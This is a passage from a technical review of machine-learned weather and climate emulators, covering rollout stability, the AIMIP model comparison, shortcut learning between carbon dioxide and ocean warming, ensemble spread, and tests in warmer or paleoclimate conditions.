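| GraphCast | day 315 | day 156 |
| AIFS | day 21 | day 516 |
| FourCastNet | day 10 | day 15 |
| FuXi | day 2 | day 109 |

Pangu-Weather settled into an unchanging state, probably because it does not receive the date as an input. In GraphCast and AIFS, excess energy appeared first in small features and then spread to larger ones.

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, attribute such failures to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large features well and small ones poorly. They derived it for a very simple network. At wavenumber k, the training signal that improves the network is roughly proportional to

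A(k) · exp(−|πk / 2w|)

where A(k) is the remaining error at that scale and w is one of the network's parameters. For small features, k is large and the exponential factor is tiny. A(k) is small as well, because the atmosphere has little energy at those scales, so training almost stops improving them. During a rollout the poorly simulated small features exchange energy with the large ones. If the large features become too strong, the run blows up. If they become too weak, the run stays within bounds but drifts away from the real climate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this cause universal, though they concede that GraphCast's instability may have another.

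Drift is easy to miss in a single weather map. Pangu-Weather's maps still looked plausible after years of simulation, but its ten-year average had strong winds high above the equator, where average winds should be close to zero.

### What keeps a run stable

Lehmann and colleagues added random noise, as large as each variable's normal variation, to the starting state. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather, while GraphCast's error grew exponentially. Aurora produced realistic weather even when it started from a picture of a cat. Stable networks evidently move any starting state towards the kind of weather they were trained on. This tendency might make them less accurate in a warmer climate, which the study did not test.

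The date strongly influences this pull. When given a January atmosphere labelled with a June date, Aurora and AIFS both moved to June temperatures within days.

Researchers retrained small versions of Aurora and SFNO, changing one feature at a time, to find out which design choices matter. Removing the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers unaltered, raised the training error by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, but Aurora stopped reproducing the seasons after 8 days and SFNO after 78. Training Aurora to predict the change over a step, as GraphCast does, made it blow up after 72 days, while the same training method improved SFNO. Versions of Aurora with grids of 0.25° and 1.5° all ran for four years without blowing up. Stability therefore does not require a coarse grid, although the coarsest version had the most accurate seasons.

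Emulators can also fail to conserve mass, because nothing in ordinary training stops a network from creating or destroying air. A spurious gain of 0.001 hPa in average surface pressure at each step would add about 118 hPa over 81 years, more than a tenth of the atmosphere. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator built to conserve dry air and moisture exactly. NeuralGCM originally completed 40-year runs from only 22 of 37 starting states. Its users now hold the global average surface pressure fixed. With this change, *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) obtained 37 simulations running from 1980 to 2023.

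Observed sea surface temperatures also help keep a simulation stable, because they repeatedly reset conditions at the lower boundary of most of the atmosphere. This works only for periods when those temperatures are already known.

Developers also select among trained models for stability and realism. Watt-Meyer and colleagues saved copies of ACE2 during training, ran each from 1940 to 2000, and kept the one with the best simulated climate. This selection matters because four networks trained the same way on a physics-based model's output varied in performance, and one was much worse. The selected version trained on ERA5 ran for 81 years, and its yearly global temperatures had an R² of 0.93 with ERA5's, where 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of the physics-based model had an R² of 0.97 with each other. ACE2's result before 2001 is partly circular because the developers used those years for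 selection, but it did about as well from 2001 to 2010, years they had kept out of training and selection.

### Five recommendations for evaluation

A stable run may still have the wrong climate, or the right one for reasons that will not hold in future. In 2024, Ullrich and colleagues made five recommendations for testing learned climate models:

1. Build on the climate community's long experience of comparing models, and use its shared code, data and diagnostic software.
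2. Assemble idealised and simplified tests of basic behaviour.
3. Study learned models alongside the other tools in use, including physics-based and simpler climate models.
4. Develop a framework for evaluation that scientists and users accept and that others can extend.
5. Find a trusted independent party to run regular comparisons.

The first recommendation gives developers a large set of ready-made tests, but most compare a simulation with the historical record, on which a network may have trained. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want tests that do not depend on that record. One example is checking whether water vapour increases by about 7% per degree of warming and global rainfall by only 1 to 2%, as theory predicts. They also propose disturbing a calm atmosphere at a single grid point and checking that the effect spreads no faster than sound.

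In one idealised test, SFNO started from an atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. The network produced the expected large wave, but the outlines of mountains and continents soon appeared in the fields because it had trained only on the real Earth. A modeller can remove the mountains from a physics-based model, but the researchers knew of no learned model that allowed this.

When a learned model disagrees with physics-based ones, they caution against assuming the learned model is wrong. They also want developers to report many measures instead of one, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test or publish only the flattering results.

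### The AIMIP experiment

*AIMIP Phase 1* carries out part of this programme. It follows the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which has compared physics-based models since 1989 by giving them the same observed ocean conditions. Six groups entered eight learned models: ACE2.1, ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen, cBottle, DLESyM, MD-1.5, NeuralGCM and a version of NeuralGCM with finer output.

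Developers train their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 only. Each model then simulates October 1978 to December 2024 five times, with observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice as inputs. The last ten years, 2015 to 2024, are the test period. DLESyM's training data runs to mid-2016, so it overlaps the first year and a half of the test period. The organisers also requested runs with an artificially warmed ocean.

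The test is easier than predicting the climate of 2015 to 2024 from 2014, because the models receive the actual ocean temperatures of those years. It checks whether the simulated atmosphere responds correctly to a warming ocean.

The organisers excluded carbon dioxide so that no network could infer the date from its steady rise. A network could otherwise lower its training error by linking a particular concentration to that year's strong El Niño, without learning anything about the gas's effects. Concentrations after 2014 are higher than any in the training data, so these memorised links would no longer help. The exclusion only partly solves the problem, because the oceans warmed over the same period and a network can still attribute the effects of carbon dioxide to sea surface temperature.

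AIMIP does not have the independent referee that Ullrich and colleagues recommended. The researcher who ran the evaluation also trained ACE2.1, one of the models tested. But ACE2.1 did poorly on several tests, so there is little sign of favouritism, and all the output is public.

### Averages, El Niño and daily variability

Most of the learned models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model chosen for comparison. This is a modest achievement, because the learned models were both trained on ERA5 and evaluated against it, whereas GFDL-CM4 was not fitted to it.

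The errors grew after 2014. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026), the average near-surface temperature error of seven AIMIP models ranged from −0.47 to +0.16 °C in the training years and from −1.15 to −0.07 °C in the test years, when every model was too cold on average.

The learned models simulated the response to El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific every few years, more convincingly. The evaluators calculated how much temperature and rainfall changed around the world for each degree of warming in the central Pacific. Most of the learned models had slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. The errors were larger after 2014, but ten years contain too few El Niños to measure the response well. The 36 years of training data include several warmings and coolings of the tropical Pacific, but only one long-term warming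 trend.

Day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10% too low for most variables, though not for rainfall. ArchesWeatherGen, which is designed to generate varied weather, came closest to ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 varied too much on many variables. The evaluators measured this for 1979, a year in the training period. Part of the shortfall over the oceans may arise because the models received sea temperatures smoothly interpolated from monthly values instead of daily ones.

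The models differed most on global warming. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the rise in global temperature after 2014 fairly well. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 greatly underestimated it, and ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 also missed much of the warming in the training years. Most models also missed the trend towards heavier rain in the central tropical Pacific, but ERA5's rainfall trends are unreliable.

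### Warming over land

Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) examined these trends in more detail in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*. They work at the University of Chicago and Nanjing University, neither of which had entered a model. The table gives warming over land from 1981 to 2014, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all runs in a group.

| Source | Land warming over 34 years |
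|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.96 °C |
| Physics-based models | 0.63 to 1.06 °C |
| AIMIP models | −0.28 to 1.18 °C |
| AIMIP models without MD-1.5 | 0.26 to 1.24 °C |

The best learned models were as accurate as the physics-based ones, and the hybrid NeuralGCM followed ERA5 closely in every run, but MD-1.5 cooled slightly and ACE2.1 warmed very little. Across several measures of temperature and humidity trends, the learned models differed from one another two to six times as much as the physics-based models did.

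A simulated temperature trend can look reasonable even when the simulation is faulty. In each run of the ArchesWeather models, land temperature jumped in a different year between 1981 and 1994, after a disturbance that began in the stratosphere. A straight line fitted through such a jump looks like warming. Allowing for the jump reduced the ratio of land to ocean warming by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

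### Right for the wrong reason

A model is right for the wrong reason when it reproduces an observed change but attributes it to the wrong cause. To see how training permits this, write the warming over land as

land warming = a · S + b · C

where S is the warming of the sea surface and C is the combined change in carbon dioxide and other outside influences, each scaled to increase by 1 between 1981 and 2014. In physics-based models, land warmed by 0.90 °C on average when everything changed, and by 0.60 °C when only the sea surface and sea ice changed. In these units a is about 0.60 and b about 0.30. A network with a = 0 and b = 0.90 would produce the same total warming. The two would disagree only if S and C stopped rising together.

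ACE2 behaves much like that network. Unlike the AIMIP entry, the original version takes carbon dioxide as an input, and it reproduces the observed warming. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the real rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration held at its average over the training years. With the concentration fixed, the land no longer warmed and the tropical atmosphere barely warmed, even though the ocean warmed as before. In the comparable experiment, the physics-based models kept two-thirds of their land warming, even though aerosols and other influences were held fixed as well as carbon dioxide.

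ACE2 may give reasonable results when the ocean and carbon dioxide change together as they did in the past, but it cannot show what either does alone. Its developers had already described its response to separate changes as not entirely realistic. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, attribute this to the correlation between the two in the training data. They added physics-based simulations in which the two vary independently, which developers who train only on ERA5 cannot do. The resulting model handled a wider range of conditions than two earlier versions combined, with fewer training examples than either.

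Leaving carbon dioxide out leads to the opposite mistake. More carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere while warming the air below, and the loss of ozone has cooled the stratosphere further. The AIMIP models receive neither as an input, yet most of them cooled the stratosphere. They had probably learned that a warmer ocean goes with a colder stratosphere, which was true in the training years, but the warmer ocean does not cause the cooling. ACE2.1 showed almost no stratospheric cooling, so it looks worse against ERA5, even though its inputs included neither cause of the cooling.

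The clearest case of memorisation involves the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of a little over two years in which the winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly. The atmosphere generates the cycle internally, so sea surface temperature does not set its timing. In every cBottle run, these winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 in the training years. From 2015 the correlation was −0.1. cBottle generates each snapshot separately, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. It must have memorised the state of the stratosphere that accompanied each month's ocean temperatures in the training data.

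cBottle's land temperatures behaved differently. Their year-to-year ups and downs matched ERA5 at least as well after 2014 as before, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.78, even though the land was 0.85 °C too cold on average. Baxter and colleagues suggest that memorisation does less damage to quantities that the inputs largely determine.

Other tests gave mixed results. Most of the learned models reproduced the southward shift of the Southern Hemisphere's summer jet stream, but ACE2.1 and ArchesWeatherGen did so without the stronger temperature contrast that normally accompanies it. Both learned and physics-based models underestimated a wave-like pattern of change in the summer winds over Europe, even though the learned models had trained on the years in which it developed. ACE2 did correctly reproduce carbon dioxide's contribution to this pattern. With carbon dioxide held fixed,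 the index of the pattern kept 31% of its strength, the same share as in the physics-based models.

A hurricane leaves a trail of cooler water behind it, so a network given observed ocean temperatures could use these trails to place its storms. In a related check, Watt-Meyer and colleagues reran ACE2 with the usual temperatures for each time of year, which contain no such trails, and obtained a very similar number and distribution of cyclones.

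### Five runs and one imperfect record

Five runs per model is a small sample. If a model were perfect, so that the real climate was equivalent to a sixth run, the real value would be the highest or lowest of the six, and so outside the range of the five, a third of the time. With 37 runs, the chance would be about 5%. An observed trend just outside one AIMIP model's range is therefore weak evidence against that model. The differences between models in land warming are much too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

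Rucker and colleagues count a trend as captured if the ERA5 trend lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of an ensemble's runs, so an ensemble with a wide spread passes more easily. By this standard, ACE2 and NeuralGCM both captured the warming high in the tropical atmosphere, which physics-based models overestimate by almost a factor of two. Both missed the increase in extreme heat in the US Southwest, which the physics-based ensemble captured. Baxter and colleagues found, however, that the version of NeuralGCM entered in AIMIP warmed the upper tropical atmosphere more strongly, much as physics-based models do.

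ERA5's trends are also uncertain. In ERA5, the air about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans becomes drier until the early 1990s and moister after that. Two other reanalyses differ, and the early drying may be an artefact of changes in the observations. None of the learned models fully reproduced the drying, so scoring them against ERA5 may again penalize correct results.

### How widely the ensembles spread

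Planners use ensembles to judge how far the climate might depart from its average. Landsberg and colleagues compared five AIMIP models with five physics-based ones from 1979 to 2014. They set aside cBottle and MD-1.5, whose runs differed from one another far too little. They measured the variance between runs of the same model, which represents natural variability, and the variance between the averages of different models. For monthly near-surface temperature over land:

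| Variance (°C²) | Learned | Physics-based |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs of one model | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| Between the models' averages | 0.73 | 2.18 |

An average of five runs still contains some natural variability, which makes models look more different than they are. The expected excess is

(variance between runs) / 5

or 0.47 for the learned models and 0.57 for the physics-based ones. Subtracting it leaves about 0.26 and 1.61. Almost two-thirds of the apparent disagreement among the learned models is therefore sampling noise, and the physics-based models really differ about six times as much.

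The learned models also produced milder extremes. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than 1 °C lower than in the physics-based models. Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86% of this gap to differences in how strongly the models respond to the seasons and the ocean, and the rest to natural variability.

The researchers checked where each ERA5 month fell within each ensemble's range of values at that place. For temperature, the learned ensemble was somewhat too narrow, but the physics-based ensemble was further off because it was too wide. This comparison covered years the learned models had trained on. In the test years, the learned models were too narrow for all three quantities examined. Someone planning for heat would underestimate the risk with the learned ensemble and tend to overestimate it with the physics-based one.

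The small variance between learned models is compatible with Baxter's finding that they disagree more than physics-based models, because the two studies measure different things. Monthly variance mostly reflects the seasons. Trends hardly affect it, since a typical difference of 0.5 °C in warming over 34 years adds only about 0.02 °C² to the variance. The learned models agree closely on the seasonal cycle, which occurs 36 times in their training data, but poorly on the warming, which occurs once. Their agreement on the seasonal cycle is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all learned it from ERA5.

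## Simulating a warmer climate

The training data contain no examples of a world 2 or 4 °C warmer than today's, and nobody has measured one. Researchers therefore judge learned models against theory, which predicts a few general features of a warmer climate, and against physics-based models, which have errors of their own. Past climates left only indirect evidence, so full maps of them also have to come from physics-based simulations.

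### Why land should warm more than the sea

AIMIP, the comparison of learned climate models, also asked for runs in which the sea surface is 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere and nothing else changes. Researchers who use physics-based models already run the 4 °C version to study clouds. They expect the air over the sea to warm about as much as the water, and the air over land to warm more.

Much of the extra warming comes from the dryness of land. In the tropics, winds a few kilometres up spread heat so efficiently that the air there is about equally warm over land and sea. Air rising from the surface has to match that temperature, and it gains heat on the way up as its water vapour condenses. The quantity that must increase equally over land and sea is therefore roughly

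T + 2.5 · q

where T is the air temperature near the surface in °C and q is the water vapour in grams per kilogram of air. Suppose that sea air at 27 °C holds 18 g/kg and warms by 4 °C. If the relative humidity stays the same, vapour increases by about 7% per degree, so q rises by 5.6 and the total by 4 + 2.5 × 5.6 = 18. Land air at the same temperature but with only 10 g/kg gains less vapour per degree, so it has to warm by almost 6 °C to reach the same total.

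### Raised sea temperatures in AIMIP

*AIMIP Phase 1* compares the learned models' responses with that of the physics-based GFDL-CM4, for which only a 4 °C run was available. The table shows the results over land and a technical detail that might explain them.

| Model | Response over land | Sea temperature supplied over land | Raised along with the sea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Warmed more than the sea | None needed | – |
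| DLESyM | Warmed more than the sea | Interpolated from the nearest sea to the east and west | Yes |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warmed, but without the extra land warming | Constant average | No |
| cBottle | Cooled | Constant 290 K (17 °C) | No |
| MD-1.5 | Cooled | Constant average, marked as missing | No |
| ACE2.1 | Cooled | None needed | – |

The models' responses differed far more than in any of the tests on recent decades. DLESyM and NeuralGCM-HRD, the version of NeuralGCM with finer output, came fairly close to GFDL-CM4. The three models that cooled the land also warmed the air over the sea too little. Rainfall responses varied as well, though most models, like GFDL-CM4, produced more rain in the tropical rain belts.

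The models that cooled the land are the same ones that greatly underestimated global warming after 2014, so comparing them with the recent record would have partly revealed the problem. That test was not sufficient, however, because the ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming fairly well and still missed the extra warming over land.

Most networks need a number at every grid point, but sea surface temperature does not exist over land, so developers have to fill the gap. If they use a constant and leave it unchanged when they raise the sea temperature, the contrast between the filled values and the sea changes at every coast in a way that never happened in training. DLESyM's filled values rose with the sea temperature, which may have helped it simulate warming over the continents.

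But the filling method doesn't explain the pattern in the table. With constant values, the ArchesWeather models warmed, while cBottle and MD-1.5 cooled. NeuralGCM and ACE2.1 don't need filled values, and they responded in opposite directions. The AIMIP evaluators conclude that other factors must matter, such as how each network design reacts to changes on very large scales. Errors in ERA5 don't fully explain the responses either. Clark and colleagues note that a version of ACE2 trained on output from the physics-based model SHiELD also cooled the land when the sea warmed uniformly.

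### Weather models started in 1955 and 2049

Forecasting weather in a different climate is easier than simulating that climate, because the model starts from weather that already belongs to it. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They made a ten-day forecast from every day of three years: 2023 from ECMWF's operational analyses, 1955 from ERA5, and 2049 from a physics-based simulation. The year 1955 was about 1.4 °C cooler than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023 and 2.9 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

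All three models made skilful forecasts in all three years, and their errors in near-surface temperature grew about as fast in 2049 as in 2023. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes driving weather over a few days may change little as the climate warms. The 2049 test somewhat favoured AIFS and GraphCast, because developers had fine-tuned both on IFS data and the simulation came from a version of the IFS.

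The average temperature, however, drifted during the forecasts. The table gives the approximate drift of the global average in °C per day.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.03 | about 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | +0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

AIFS drifted towards its training climate, warming the colder climate and cooling the warmer one. It cooled the 2049 climate by 0.4 °C in ten days, more than a quarter of the temperature difference between 2049 and 2023. Pangu-Weather cools in any climate, usually by 0.03 °C a day, and its extra cooling in 2049 was the same as AIFS's. GraphCast had no overall drift in 2049, but only because it cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by amounts that cancelled out.

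Over land, the pattern of the models' drift closely resembled the differences between 2023 and 2049, which is strong evidence that they were returning to familiar conditions. All three also cooled the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where much of the sea ice had melted in the simulation. They receive no information about sea ice, so they drifted towards temperatures typical of the old ice cover. Such errors are small in a ten-day forecast, but they would remove most of the warming from a long simulation.

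Developers can also use the historical record to create a smaller shift. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests models trained on data from 1979–1988 against data from 2019–2025, and models trained on the cooler season against the warmer one. It concludes that learned emulators are not robust.

### Warming one patch of sea at a time

A uniform change in sea temperature tests only one response. The atmosphere also reacts differently depending on where the sea warms, and this affects how much the planet warms overall. The Earth's energy budget can be written as

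N = F + R

where N is the net energy the planet gains, F is the direct effect of influences such as carbon dioxide, and R is the change in radiation caused by surface warming. A warmer surface normally sends more energy to space, which makes R negative and limits the warming. Satellites measure N, but nobody can measure R separately, so estimates of it have come from models.

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, estimated R with ACE2. They warmed one patch of sea by up to 2 °C, ran the model for 12 years, and measured the change in global radiation. They repeated this for 109 patches covering the oceans, once warmer and once cooler, for 2,616 simulated years in total. ACE2 needed a few days for this, compared with a few weeks for most physics-based models. The result is a map of how strongly global radiation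 responds to each part of the ocean, and with it R can be estimated for any pattern of warming:

R ≈ Σ a_j · g_j · T_j

Here T_j is the warming at ocean point j, g_j is the map's value there, and a_j is the share of the ocean that the point represents.

ACE2's map of responses to local ocean warming resembled the average of five physics-based models, though its local effects were weaker. Warming the tropical western Pacific increased the energy lost to space, and warming the subtropical eastern Pacific reduced it. Tall clouds over the western Pacific carry heat high into the atmosphere, and winds spread it eastward. The warmer air aloft traps moisture near the cooler eastern ocean, where more low cloud forms and reflects sunlight. Warming the eastern ocean itself thins that cloud. The match is a success for ACE2 because it learned these responses from ERA5, which contains no such isolated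 patches of warming.

The map failed when Van Loon and colleagues multiplied it by observed sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020. R should have become more negative as the world warmed, but ACE2's estimate did not. ACE2 also failed to reproduce ERA5's yearly radiation when it ran directly with the historical sea temperatures, even in years it had trained on. The researchers suspect that ACE2 fails partly because it does not conserve energy. ERA5 is also poor training data for this purpose, since its own trend in N is wrong.

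The estimate depends on the size and sign of the patches, in the physics-based models as well as in ACE2. ACE2's history looked more realistic with patches warmed by 4 °C. An earlier version of the emulator, trained on the output of a weather model, produced a history comparable to the physics-based ones even though its map was noisy and partly wrong, perhaps because its errors cancelled. Checking only the map or only the history could therefore mislead.

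### Why the usual statistics do not determine the response

A model can reproduce how a system normally behaves and still respond wrongly when something pushes it. ACE2, which credited carbon dioxide with warming that the ocean causes, is one example, and a model can confuse two patches of sea in the same way. Suppose that R depends on their temperatures A and B:

real system: R = −3A + B
surrogate: R = −A − B

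If the patches always warm and cool together by the same amount, both formulas give −2 for each degree of warming. But if only B warms, the surrogate gets the sign wrong. If the patches' temperatures are highly but not perfectly correlated, the data contain some information about each patch's separate effect, but a network may need a very long record to learn it.

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, examines a related difficulty, in which part of the system is hidden. The test system has three variables that influence one another, with random noise. To measure a response, Falasca gives one variable a small nudge in a very large number of runs and compares them with runs without it:

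response at time t = (average with the nudge − average without) / size of the nudge

When forcings are small, the response to any sustained forcing is the sum of the responses to a series of brief ones. A model that simulates the responses to brief forcings correctly will therefore also be correct for other small forcings.

A neural network trained on all three variables for ten million time steps reproduced their usual statistics and their responses to a nudge, including changes in variability. Falasca then made two of the variables much faster and trained the network on only the slow one. The hidden variables still affected the slow one, so the network had to represent their influence as randomness. With noise of constant strength, it got the usual statistics wrong and missed the change in variability after a nudge. With noise that depended on the state, it reproduced the usual statistics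 well, but the effect of a nudge still faded too slowly. Averaging the data over ten time steps before training largely corrected this, because it smoothed out the fast variables' influence.

The experiment shows that the problem exists even with practically unlimited data. It does not show how large the problem is in a particular climate emulator, and Falasca does not extend the argument to short-range weather forecasts. But ERA5 also leaves out a lot, including most small-scale motion, and the emulators use only some of its variables.

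As an alternative, Falasca proposes a small model built for one question. For the radiation problem that ACE2 had trouble with, the model represents the sea surface with 20 large patterns and global radiation with a single number. Falasca trained it on 600 simulated years from GFDL-CM4 with constant carbon dioxide. Given sea temperatures from a GFDL-CM4 run in which carbon dioxide increased by 1% a year, it estimated a radiation trend of −0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in GFDL-CM4 after removing carbon dioxide's direct effect. It was less successful at reproducing how long anomalies last, and its estimates of changes in variability were too unreliable to report.

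### An ocean emulator in the mid-Holocene

During the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit was slightly different, which changed how sunlight was distributed over the seasons and latitudes. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, used this period to test ocean emulators. They trained a network to predict temperature and salinity at each depth one month ahead, using about 290 years of a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They ran the trained network with the sunlight, winds and surface heating from the same physics-based model's mid-Holocene simulation.

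The mid-Holocene simulation tests an emulator on a new pattern of forcing with few new extremes. In any region, at most 0.01% of its temperature and salinity values fall outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide. An emulator that fails this test is very unlikely to succeed in a warmer climate.

Subel and Zanna compared the emulator's change between the two climates with the physics-based model's. The correlation between the two changes measures how closely their spatial patterns match. The amplitude ratio is the spatial variation of the emulator's change divided by that of the physics-based model's, so a value below 1 means the emulator's response is too weak.

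| Change from pre-industrial to mid-Holocene temperatures | Correlation | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between autumn and spring, top 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average, top 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Average, top 1,000 m of the whole Pacific | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Average, top 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Average, top 1,000 m of the Southern Ocean | 0.59 | 0.46 |
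| Average, top 1,000 m of the Indian Ocean | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The emulator did best on the seasons and near the surface. Its response was consistently too weak, and it missed the slow cooling of deeper water. Between depths of 200 and 1,000 m, the global correlation with the true change was only 0.01. The response was too weak because the emulator was run in a climate it wasn't trained on. When Subel and Zanna trained a second emulator on the mid-Holocene and ran each in its own training climate, the difference between the two matched the true seasonal change almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99 and a ratio of 1.03.

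Some of the emulator's success also comes from its inputs. The surface heating already reflects how the ocean responded in the physics-based model, so a network could infer part of that response from it. To test this, Subel and Zanna trained a similar network that receives only the surface conditions, not the state of the ocean. In the tropical Pacific, it reproduced the average change as well as the emulator did, with a correlation of 0.77. For the seasonal change, its correlation was only 0.27, so there the emulator must have used something it had learned about how the ocean evolves.

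Training error was a poor guide to how well a network simulated the mid-Holocene response. Subel and Zanna saved copies of each network at different stages of training. Most had similar errors in the training climate, but their mid-Holocene responses varied widely, and a lower error sometimes went with a worse response. Late in training, the average Pacific correlation of the two pre-industrial networks fell to 0.21 and 0.12. They detected this decline only from the mid-Holocene test, and the results they report come from before it. The table therefore shows what the method can achieve more than what a developer would get by picking the copy with the lowest error.

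### Training on simulated climates

Clark and colleagues separated the effects of carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature by adding physics-based simulations in which the two vary independently. Their work builds on the model in *ACE2-SOM* (2024), which couples ACE2 to a slab ocean, a simplified ocean with no currents whose surface layer warms or cools according to the heat it receives. In each six-hour step, the water temperature changes by

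ΔT = (H + Q) · Δt / (c · h)

where H is the heat flux that ACE2 predicts at the surface, Q is a prescribed term that stands in for the heat moved by currents, c is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water, and h is the depth of the layer. An error in ACE2's heat flux now affects the ocean as well. With a layer 50 m deep, a constant error of 10 watts per square metre would warm the water by only 0.001 °C per step but by about 1.5 °C in a year, if nothing offset it.

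The surrogate was trained on SHiELD simulations of climates that had fully adjusted to the recent concentration of carbon dioxide, or to two or four times that concentration. Clark and colleagues report that it accurately reproduced a climate with three times the recent concentration, which was not in its training data, and did reasonably well when the concentration rose by 2% a year. When the concentration suddenly quadrupled, the simulated atmosphere jumped almost immediately to the fully warmed state, although the ocean had barely begun to warm, and the simulation did not conserve energy. In the training data, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean.

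Clark and colleagues trained the 2026 model on nine additional five-year SHiELD simulations, designed to break the link between sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide. In these simulations, the sea surface warms steadily by 1 °C a year, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumps to a new random value every 30 days. The values range from a quarter to four times a central level, which is itself one, two or four times the 1997 concentration. Clark and colleagues also correct the air temperature by the same small amount everywhere after each step, so that the surrogate conserves energy as well as SHiELD does. With both changes, the surrogate reproduced SHiELD's response to a 4 °C warmer sea surface and to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Copies trained without the added simulations could not separate the effects of sea surface warming and carbon dioxide.

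These tests are no longer extrapolations, because the new training runs include seas up to 5 °C warmer. The method is therefore reliable where the training simulations cover the conditions of interest, but the surrogate inherits SHiELD's errors. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the model cannot vary other influences on the climate and has only a simplified ocean, land and sea ice. At about 775 simulated years a day on one H100 chip, it can simulate many more scenarios than SHiELD, but running it cannot show whether SHiELD's warming is right. Physics-based models differ in how much warming they produce, so a planner who wants the range of possible futures would need surrogates of several such models.

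### Keeping some of the physics

Hybrid models calculate part of the answer from known physical laws, which limits what the network has to extrapolate. Clark and colleagues describe how Mahesh and colleagues (2026) use a physical formula to calculate how extra carbon dioxide changes the heating of cloud-free air, then add the result to ACE's forecast at every step. Mahesh and colleagues also redesigned the network so that each prediction depends more on nearby conditions. With prescribed sea temperatures, the model gave the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. Nobody has shown that it would remain accurate over a long run in which the ocean responds, and the formula leaves out the quick reaction of clouds.

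Simple conservation laws can also help. *FloeNet* (2026) describes a mass-conserving emulator of the sea ice in one climate model, and reports that building in such physical knowledge made the emulator more accurate in both colder and warmer climates. As with SHiELD's surrogate, accuracy was measured against the parent model.

NeuralGCM's result in the AIMIP runs is the best evidence for hybrids trained on the historical record, because it simulated the extra warming over land without training on simulations of warmer climates. It is weaker evidence that the physics in the model was the reason, since DLESyM, which has no equation solver, did about as well. The solver's equations hold in any climate, but the network learned the effects of clouds, convection and radiation from the recent climate. Clouds are also the largest source of uncertainty in physics-based models.
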